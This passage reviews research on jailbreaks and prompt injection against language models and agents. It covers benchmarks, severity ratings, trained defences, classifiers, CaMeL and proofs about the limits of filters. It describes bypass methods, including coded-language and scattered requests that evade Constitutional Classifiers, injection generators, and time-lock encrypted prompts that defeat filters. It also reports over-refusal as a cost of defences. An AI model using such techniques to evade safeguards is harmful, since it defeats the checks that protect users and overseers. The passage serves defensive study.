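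Definitions are difficult partly because harm has no formal meaning and partly because of the data. Earlier researchers trained a classifier on one set of pictures and tested it on another. A company that trains on much of the internet has no clean test set, and usually doesn't publish what it used. This makes it hard to test membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. Some researchers have used texts written after a model's training ended as examples it wasn't trained on. But those texts also differ from the training data in date and subject, so a method that appears to succeed may only be distinguishing old text from new.

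Strong attacks and defences are hard to develop without a precise definition of harmful output. An attacker who wants a misclassified image can follow the gradient of a loss function, but no loss function captures "harmful", so automated attacks on language models optimise for substitutes, such as a response that begins by agreeing to the request. Weak attacks leave defenders with little to train or test against. When an attacker can also change the model's weights, the search may cover a thousand times as many dimensions, with many more settings to choose. If an attack on a tamper-resistant model fails, the defence may have worked or the attack may have been badly tuned, and the published result will look the same in either case.

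The model being tested can also change between evaluations, a problem that never arose with images. Companies update their hosted models without notice and often patch an attack soon after somebody reports it. Suppose one group finds in March that a jailbreak works 60% of the time, and another finds in June that it works 20% of the time. The company may have trained the model against the attack or added a filter around it, or the groups may have used different judges, and outsiders usually can't tell which. FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol at different times, so their results may have this problem. Comparisons are also difficult because some testers, such as Cisco, remove a product's filters while others leave them on.

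Patching is good for users, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, but it hinders research because nobody can repeat an experiment on a system that no longer exists. Open-weight models avoid this problem, though in early 2025 few worked well enough as agents to be useful for studying prompt injection.

### The case against the pessimists

Rando and colleagues raise several objections to their own position, one of which is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally taken on real ones. Small changes to pixels were always a simplified stand-in for actual attacks. Researchers studied them because they were hard enough to drive progress, and because any model that was robust in the real world would have to withstand them. On this view, an imprecise measurement of a real danger is more useful than a precise measurement of an artificial one. Rando and colleagues largely agree where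 the harm is clear, and accept that showing a model can be made to produce dangerous material is useful even if nobody can quantify the danger. They object to papers that claim scientific progress from similarly imprecise evidence, and ask researchers to say whether a paper is meant to demonstrate a real harm or to advance the science.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot has only to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while a classifier must label a cat correctly in every picture. Some researchers hope to find the internal directions that precede such outputs and block them, but this approach has done poorly so far. Adaptive attacks later succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which works on a model's internal representations. Similar detectors for adversarial images also eventually failed, and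 users can request the same knowledge in many forms, including a series of innocent questions.

A more practical objection is that companies don't need a perfect model, because several layers of imperfect safeguards can make failure rare enough. Rando and colleagues reply that these layered systems are complicated and secret, which stops outsiders from testing them properly, and that security by secrecy has a poor record in other fields. This is a good argument for letting outsiders test the systems, but it doesn't show that the layers fail.

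The last objection, that newer models are harder to attack, has strengthened the most since. The reply to it, that worst-case security has barely improved, still seems right about whether any attack exists, because expert testers keep finding them, but it is out of date about how much effort an attack takes. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreaks of the two best-defended models, and experts who once needed minutes have needed hours. Measuring attackers' effort can show this change, which success rates on fixed tests could not have shown.

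### What the benchmarks leave out

Even a careful benchmark measures only the attacks it contains. Iyer and colleagues used their classification of attacks, which covers 932 papers, to check which kinds the public benchmarks test. They drew up a 24-cell grid whose four rows are the attacker's possible goals: getting past safety training, hijacking a system or its tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, grouped by the layer of defence they get past.

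They then placed three main benchmarks on the grid. HarmBench tests 18 jailbreak methods on 510 forbidden behaviours and falls entirely within the row for safety training. InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo, with 629, both test whether planted instructions can hijack agents or steal information. Together the three cover at most six of the 24 cells. Adding three more jailbreak benchmarks did not fill the largest gaps. None of the six tests attacks that disrupt a service or work through a model's internals, although published attacks of these kinds have multiplied the tokens a model uses 46-fold and reached success rates of 96%.

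The headline figure of 25% understates coverage in one respect, because the six covered cells hold 409 of the 507 attack types in the classification, or 81%. Five of the 24 cells contain no known attack type, including one of the six that the benchmarks cover. But a cell counts as covered if a benchmark tests anything in it, and HarmBench uses only 18 methods to represent 364 attack types. Iyer and colleagues' grid also puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, although they claim that no two of the three main benchmarks overlap.

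A language model did most of the sorting. People who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 92% of them, and a second model put 80.5% of the same attacks in the same cell as the first did, so the counts are approximate. The empty row for service disruption is more reliable because it depends on what the benchmarks test, not on fine distinctions between techniques. A company could score well on all six benchmarks without knowing whether an attacker could run up its computing bill.

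### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

An attack's success rate doesn't measure what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that works once in twenty tries but produces a new way into hospital networks could do more harm than one that works nine times in ten but produces a program anyone can already download. In 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cyber tasks. Companies and officials had no agreed way to discuss how serious the jailbreak was.

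The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has proposed one. It released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 and invited comments until 21 December. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and gives each one four scores from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws, and reports that the Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

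| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable in a cyberattack as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person must steer the model throughout | A novice can start a largely automated attack |
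| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The capability scores measure severity, the two ease scores measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence because it sets both a lower and an upper limit on the rest. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, it adds little danger however easily it spreads. A flaw that scores zero may still need attention, but ordinary policies and security ratings can deal with it.

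An older scale shows what happens without this rule. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak out of ten from the share of vendors affected (V), the share of models affected (M), the share of subjects it can be adapted to (S) and the quality of the output (Q):

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3Q)

A jailbreak that worked on every model and produced accurate but freely available information could get a ten on the older score, while the Forum would give it a capability gain of zero. The older score still helps show how widely a weakness spreads, but it would be a poor guide to which flaw to fix first.

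Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026. It uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how the baseline moves. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The draft lets assessors use their own judgement to raise the calculated rating, for example when no quick fix exists, but never to lower it.

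The moving baseline is useful to an engineer deciding what to repair this week, but much less useful to a regulator. If three companies release models that readily help with a kind of attack, a jailbreak that extracts the same help from a fourth company's model gains the attacker nothing, and the jailbreak's rating falls. A company's safeguards therefore look better when its competitors' are worse. Assessors must also judge what attackers could have done without the jailbreak, and experts may disagree about that as easily as judges disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

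Unlike a success rate, which describes a model's behaviour across a test, a severity rating describes one jailbreak that somebody has already found. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, instead of by the technique. A company can apply that advice to every jailbreak in its records and still not know how many it hasn't found.

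## Defences inside the model and around it

A developer can defend a language model by training it further to respond better to hostile text, or by adding protections around it, such as filters on its inputs and outputs or limits on what an agent can do with its tools. A trained defence stays with the model when its weights are copied, although an attacker who has the weights can often undo it, while a filter stays on the company's servers. Training makes a model less likely to obey an attacker but never rules it out, whereas removing an agent's access to payment tools prevents it from paying a criminal, whatever it has read.

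Defences can also use extra computing time, make a model refuse harmless requests, or stop an agent from finishing tasks it would otherwise complete. Evaluations should therefore report how much useful work the defended system still does alongside the attack success rate.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training applies to text the formula that Mądry and colleagues used for pictures. Let x be a task, a an attack text that somebody could add to it, and L a loss that is high when a model with weights θ does what the attacker wants or fails at the user's task. The developer tries to solve

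minimise over θ: the average over x of [ the maximum of L(θ, x, a) over all attack texts a ]

Developers have no efficient way to find the strongest attacks, so they train models on attacks that a search has found. The quality of the search therefore limits how well the defence works. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as common practice in industry, and cites OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Atlas and Google's on Gemini.

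The right response also depends on the kind of attack. A model can refuse a jailbreak, but an agent that encounters a prompt injection has to ignore the planted text and still use the rest of the document to answer the user.

### Training on internal states

Latent adversarial training avoids the search over text. It disturbs the model's internal activations h and trains the model to behave well anyway:

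minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, h + δ) over all disturbances δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Activations vary continuously, so gradients can be used to find a harmful disturbance δ, as they are with pictures, again within a size limit ε. Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed this method, latent adversarial training, in 2024 for developers who don't know what a future attack will look like. Many different texts may lead to a similar internal state, so a single disturbance can stand in for all of them. In their experiments, the method usually protected against unfamiliar attacks better than ordinary adversarial training, with less damage to normal performance. Its weakness is the choice of δ. Some disturbances match no text that anyone could write, so training against them is wasted effort, and a real attack may move the activations further than ε allows.

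Developers can also try to disrupt the representations behind harmful output. The best-known method is Circuit Breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Write h₀ for the original model's activations and h for the retrained model's. In simplified form, training minimises

(similarity of h and h₀ on harmful text) + λ × (distance between h and h₀ on harmless text)

where λ sets the balance. If the retrained model starts to write something harmful, its internal state moves away from anything it could turn into a coherent answer. The developer doesn't have to anticipate each route an attacker might take, because the training targets the destination. But adaptive attacks later got past Circuit Breakers every time. A likely reason is that training covers only a sample of harmful text, and attackers can look for wording that the model represents differently.

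### Rules and ranks

A model can also learn to reason through a written safety policy before it answers, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. He et al. cite evidence that this improves resistance to unseen attacks, which is plausible because a rule can cover cases that no training example did. The reasoning uses extra tokens, and forged facts in the context can still mislead the model.

Safety policies are less help against prompt injection, because there the model has to learn whose instructions count. StruQ trains it by imitation, showing it documents that contain planted instructions together with the answers it should give if those instructions were absent. SecAlign uses pairs of answers, one that serves the user (y⁺) and one that obeys the injection (y⁻), and roughly speaking trains the model to

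maximise over θ: log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻)

so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea to a full ranking, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. All three leave the context as a single sequence of tokens, and the model still has to judge where each piece came from.

### When more training attacks don't help

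In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether an agent trained on more successful attacks would resist more of them. They used two attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both train a language model to write injections through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that work.

He and colleagues ran both generators against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked much stronger. It hijacked the model at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. They used three attacks that neither copy had seen, two of which could revise an injection about 250 times. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's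 larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

They repeated the experiment with another model, Llama-8B, with a second training method, and with attacks from their own generator, PIPETTE. The table shows in how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack worked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
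|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* correctly reports that the bigger collection did worse in three of four tests, but only the first row shows a gap of more than two tasks. If the 40 results for each copy in that row were independent and both copies were equally robust, a gap of eight or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. On Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of quantity. He and colleagues also chose tasks in which simple attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates measure robustness on known weak spots. It is safer to conclude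 that a generator that beat twice as many practice tasks produced no visible gain in robustness.

He and colleagues suggest that the generators repeat themselves because, once a generator finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, reusing it is the easiest way to earn reward. Both generators have some way of encouraging variety, but they measure variety in the wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

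To check this, He and colleagues had language models extract the techniques from each collection and rate, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising early. PIPETTE gives its generator an extra reward, equal to

(1 if the attack works, otherwise 0) × (1 − how well known techniques explain it)

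and its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The agents trained on its attacks were also the hardest to hijack in every row of the table. However, PIPETTE's collections were the largest as well, at 8,299 and 2,112 attacks, so this part of the experiment does not separate variety from quantity. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement either, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

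### Keeping the agent useful

The imitation-trained agents look the most robust in the table, partly because they did less. An agent that gives up whenever a document contains a command is hard to hijack, but it isn't very useful. Llama-8B completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks before any retraining and only 15 after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks.

Reinforcement learning can reward the agent for finishing its work, but a simple reward is a blunt instrument. Let U be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A be 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The usual reward is

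r = U × (1 − A)

An agent scores zero if it obeys the injection or if it ignores it but stops halfway through its task, so the score doesn't show which mistake to correct.

PIPETTE makes two changes. It trains the agent to ask, before each action, whether the last thing it read tried to redirect it and whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. It also scores individual tokens. During training the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so the software can compute

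score = log [ P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it) ]

and reinforce the tokens that belong to the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, the simple reward alone cut the success of one unseen attack from 46.19% to 3.57%, but ordinary tasks completed fell from 60 to 58 of 97. With both additions the attack succeeded 1.43% of the time and the agent completed 63.

He and colleagues also compared PIPETTE with other trained defences. These included Meta-SecAlign, which adapts SecAlign for agents, and SecOPD, which trains a model reading a poisoned document to act as if it had seen the clean one. The table shows results against the stronger of two search programs, which was allowed up to 248 attempts per task.

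| Model | Defence | Tasks hijacked, of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7 | 39 |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 5 | 29 |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 1 | 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 28 | 91 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 12 | 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2 | 90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in instruction hierarchy | 37 | 49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 4 | 48 |

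OpenAI trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with its instruction hierarchy, and the search still hijacked it in 37 tasks. The hierarchy may have helped somewhat, but He and colleagues had no version of the model trained without it for comparison.

PIPETTE's results are impressive, but the attacks used to test it were fairly weak. The search programs used a 4-billion-parameter attacking model and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. They hijacked Meta-SecAlign in only 12.5% of tasks, while the better-resourced attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against it 96% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap is a good reason to doubt that PIPETTE's hijacking rates would stay this low under stronger attacks. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, also cites a study in which white-box attackers got past each of eight agent defences more than half the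 time.

### Classifiers around the model

The best-documented defence outside the model is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer trains them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list might permit an explanation of household chemicals and forbid advice on purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category, and other software translates them, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the form of known jailbreaks. The developer trains the classifiers on the results and a stock of harmless text. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate more examples.

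The original system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's answer. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None got answers to all ten with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computation required by 23.7% and refusals of users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase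 that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a protected model. It withstood the attacks for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had answers to all eight questions, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, so they don't show how long any one of them needed. Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week and an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. Somebody trying to make a weapon would have to test the answer in a laboratory.

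### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general ways past the original design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through a longer text, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier reading only the answer. These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between those two scores is worrying because it suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

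The new system reads the answer together with the request, which makes coded language easier to spot but initially raised the classifiers' computing cost by 50%. Cunningham and colleagues recovered this by screening all traffic with something cheap and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The cheap screen is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations h that the model computes anyway:

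P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts any score into a probability. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes almost no computation. The training averages the score over 16 tokens so that one misleading word doesn't stop an answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

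Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the protected model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Added computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
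| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier screens first | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe screens first (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* clearly saves money, costing about 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4, but the gain in security is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts. Even if security had not improved, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts across the three newer designs, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, though the counts are too small to rank the three designs.

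Anthropic also claims that the refusal rate for harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, however, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is about a third.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. But experts using automated tools have, with substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks of a classifier system of this kind.

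Classifiers should work best when the forbidden subject is easy to recognise. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but a programmer repairing a security flaw and a criminal exploiting it may ask nearly the same question. This problem affected Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the jailbreak behind the US government's restrictions presented a security exercise as ordinary code repair. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) says that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't predict how the classifier would handle a new one. Techzine adds that the wider safety margin now catches some clearly harmless requests.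 According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic said that no company can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

### Separating the plan from the data

A classifier has to recognise an attack to stop it. System designers can instead assume that some injections will fool the model, and restrict what it can do afterwards. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login to a system does not establish which actions an agent may take there. For example, an assistant needs permission to send email, but that permission shouldn't cover every message an attacker might trick it into sending.

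CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts this into practice with two models and an interpreter. A planning model receives the user's request but not the untrusted data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model handles the untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or denies the call.

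The separation of planner and reader comes from an earlier proposal by Willison. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that separation alone protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them. An attacker may still corrupt that data, for instance by supplying a false address for an email the user wants to send, and the tags are meant to catch this.

Take the email assistant again, and suppose the user asks it to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to a colleague, Priya.

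| Part of the system | What it does |
|---|---|
| Planning model | Reads only the user's request and writes a program: fetch the messages, have the reader summarise them, look up Priya's address in the contacts, send the summary |
| Interpreter | Fetches the messages and tags each with its sender and permitted readers |
| Reading model | Summarises the messages, including the newsletter that asks for tulips, and returns text |
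| Interpreter | Stores the summary as a value that carries the tags of every message behind it |
| Policy | Checks where the address came from and whether Priya may see the contents; allows the email, denies it or asks the user |

An injection that tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger fails because the reading model has no tool for sending mail and its output cannot add a step to the program. For the same reason, the attacker from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues could no longer make the assistant mark the email about the contract deadline as read. A message that gives a false address for Priya also fails, because the program takes the address from the contacts. If the user had asked the assistant to use an address from one of the messages, the tag would mark it as untrusted and the policy could stop the email.

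The tulips are a different matter because the reading model writes the summary, and an injection can still make it add a recommendation, change a meeting time or leave out the contract deadline. Priya would then receive a misleading summary through an authorised route. A developer could reduce the risk by having the model summarise each message separately, so that a newsletter could distort only its own summary. An ordinary lie in a message would still get through, and CaMeL was not designed to stop attacks by the user.

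The policy also has to be right. If it lets Priya see everything, private details from other people's messages may reach her. If it's too strict, the assistant will keep asking for permission, and users tend to stop reading requests they see all day. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the restricted version of Python keeps some flexible features that make it hard to check a program's data flows before it runs.

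### What the separation costs

He and colleagues tested CaMeL on two small models against five fixed attacks. On Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded 1.71% of the time on average, compared with 33.29% without a defence. The agent completed 56 of 97 ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it. On Llama-8B it completed 40 with CaMeL and 39 without, so the defence reduced normal performance little or not at all.

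The drop in task completion was larger during attacks, when Qwen3-4B completed the user's task 37.05% of the time with CaMeL and 44.48% with no defence. PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, lowered completion to 25.52% because the agent lost the information it needed along with the injection. PIPETTE raised completion to 57.86%, and its attack success rate, 0.48%, was lower than CaMeL's.

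PIPETTE's own developers produced these results using fixed attacks, and trained defences usually look best under those conditions. CaMeL's protection doesn't require the model to recognise a new attack, so it should work better against an attacker who adapts, but He and colleagues didn't test that. Both models were also small, and a stronger planner might write better programs.

CaMeL works least well when the next step depends on what the agent reads. If the user says "do whatever Bob asks in his last email", the planner cannot write the program without knowing what Bob asked. The system must then refuse, involve the user, or let Bob's text influence the plan. The last option brings back the risk of prompt injection.

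### The Rule of Two

Many companies will not rebuild their agents around a planner and an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, partly inspired by Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of the following properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
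- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file, even if no data leaves the system. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions.

The email assistant has all three, and Meta describes three ways to remove one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders. That would block the newsletter, but it would also block new customers, and mail from a friend's hacked account would still get through. It could run without private data, but then it would be useful only for testing. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has approved the draft. This last option is the most practical, but it relies on the user reading the draft, and Meta acknowledges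 that people may confirm a warning without looking. Even a careful user can approve the wrong thing if forged data, like that of Choi and colleagues, has misled the agent.

An agent can follow the rule and still do harm. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can post in public, but has no private data, could still spread an attacker's spam. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, not lesser ones such as a misleading answer. The rule also lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. For example, an agent may browse the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. This prevents theft of the files, but any planted instruction is still in the context and can distort what the agent tells its user about them.

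Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably. It concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to some of the agents people most want, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve a step.

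## What can be proved about attacks and defences

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every attack in a stated set, including attacks nobody has invented. It can also show that every defence of a certain kind must fail in some case. Both kinds of proof hold only under their assumptions, and most disagreement in this field is about whether those assumptions describe real products.

### Prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour

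Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the rest:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Any model fits this equation, so the substantial assumptions are about P₋. It must behave badly after every possible prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from P₊, meaning that each further sentence of text drawn from P₋ adds, on average, at least β to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the text came from P₋.

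A prompt s then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after s = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If α is one in a million, the log-odds start at about −13.8. If each sentence adds one unit, 14 sentences bring the bad component to roughly even odds, and 20 make it a favourite at nearly 500 to 1. Safety training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would cost the attacker only seven more sentences. In general, the theorem guarantees a successful prompt of length

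(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

where ε is the permitted gap between the model's average behaviour score and the bad component's. The length is finite for any α above zero.

Some common protections force the attacker to use a longer prompt but do not make the attack impossible. A protective system prompt increases the length needed roughly in proportion to its own length. If the developer draws n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log(n)/β more sentences, or about seven for 1,000 answers in the example. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to outweigh them.

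Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chat model. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Text from the copy made the chat model disagreeable after about three sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Such attacks take few resources, so the theorem is relevant to ordinary attackers as well as those with unlimited resources. The theorem is also consistent with the finding that many-shot jailbreaks work better as they get longer.

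However, it is much easier to get a model to express disagreeable opinions than to give a correct recipe for a nerve agent. The theorem covers how badly the next sentence scores, not whether it is accurate. A language model also gives every string of tokens some probability, which isn't enough for the theorem to apply. A string with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ need not belong to any component that stays bad after every prompt. Even if it did, the attacker would need about 2,300 sentences at one unit each, which a developer can prevent by limiting the length of prompts. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, not to a model with classifiers around it.

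Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend the argument to models with filters. They reason that safety training makes harmful outputs rarer but leaves them possible, and that a filter with limited computing power may not catch the rest. In their tests, the rate of harmful outputs fell with more filtering but levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence because they identified harmful outputs with a keyword rule, which can flag harmless answers. Those alone could keep the measured rate above zero.

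### Cancelling a rule in the prompt

*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how a network comes to ignore a rule in its prompt. It studies rules of the form "if P and Q, then R", with examples from the game Minecraft. A player who has a sheep can make wool, and a player who has wool can make string. A player who has a log can make a stick, and a player who has string and a stick can make a fishing rod. A correct reasoner keeps every known fact, applies every rule whose conditions hold, and concludes nothing else.

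They proved that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can do this with a single layer if the input is not too long. They also proved that a short suffix can make the same network violate each of the three requirements. The network applies rules by addition. When a rule's conditions hold, the network adds 1 to the entry for the rule's conclusion, and a later step turns positive totals into "true". If the suffix adds −1 to the entry for string, the total returns to zero and the network never concludes that the player can make a fishing rod.

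Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next step. Another theorem shows that, under a mild condition on the network, an attacker can always construct an input that receives more attention than a chosen rule. The weights add up to one, so the rule then has less influence.

The attacks that delete a fact or suppress a rule also worked on small reasoners trained from data, but the one meant to force an arbitrary conclusion did not. Xue and colleagues also ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search for attack text, against GPT-2 models trained on the Minecraft task. Successful attacks reduced attention to the suppressed rule, from 0.95 to 0.30 in one layer. Rule suppression fully succeeded in 29% of one-step problems and 11% of problems with up to five steps.

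The proof doesn't limit what real defences can achieve. Its suffixes contain negative numbers that may not correspond to any text a person could type, and its main attacks target one deliberately simple network. Xue and colleagues call the connection to large models "only correlational" and exclude rules learned in safety training. Their work is more useful as a hypothesis about how attacks work, which researchers can test by measuring attention during an attack.

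### Filters that do less work than the model

A company can put a filter in front of its model to block harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a model that obeys disguised harmful prompts which no filter can distinguish from innocent ones. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see inside it, that innocent prompts are highly varied, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers.

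The standard time-lock puzzle asks for the remainder when

r^(2ᵗ)

is divided by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, a solver has to square r and take the remainder t times in succession. Somebody who knows the primes can take a shortcut and finish in a few thousand multiplications, even if t is a billion.

In the proof, the attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, so the model's output reads like an innocent prompt. The target model recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter can't decrypt the request because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

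Ball and colleagues concede that this target model is contrived, since ordinary chatbots do not look for puzzles in their prompts. The theorem shows that low-compute prompt filters cannot protect every possible model, though one might still protect a particular product. However, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the underlying weakness, a filter with fewer resources than its model, also exists in unmodified commercial systems, which makes the theorem harder to dismiss as a curiosity.

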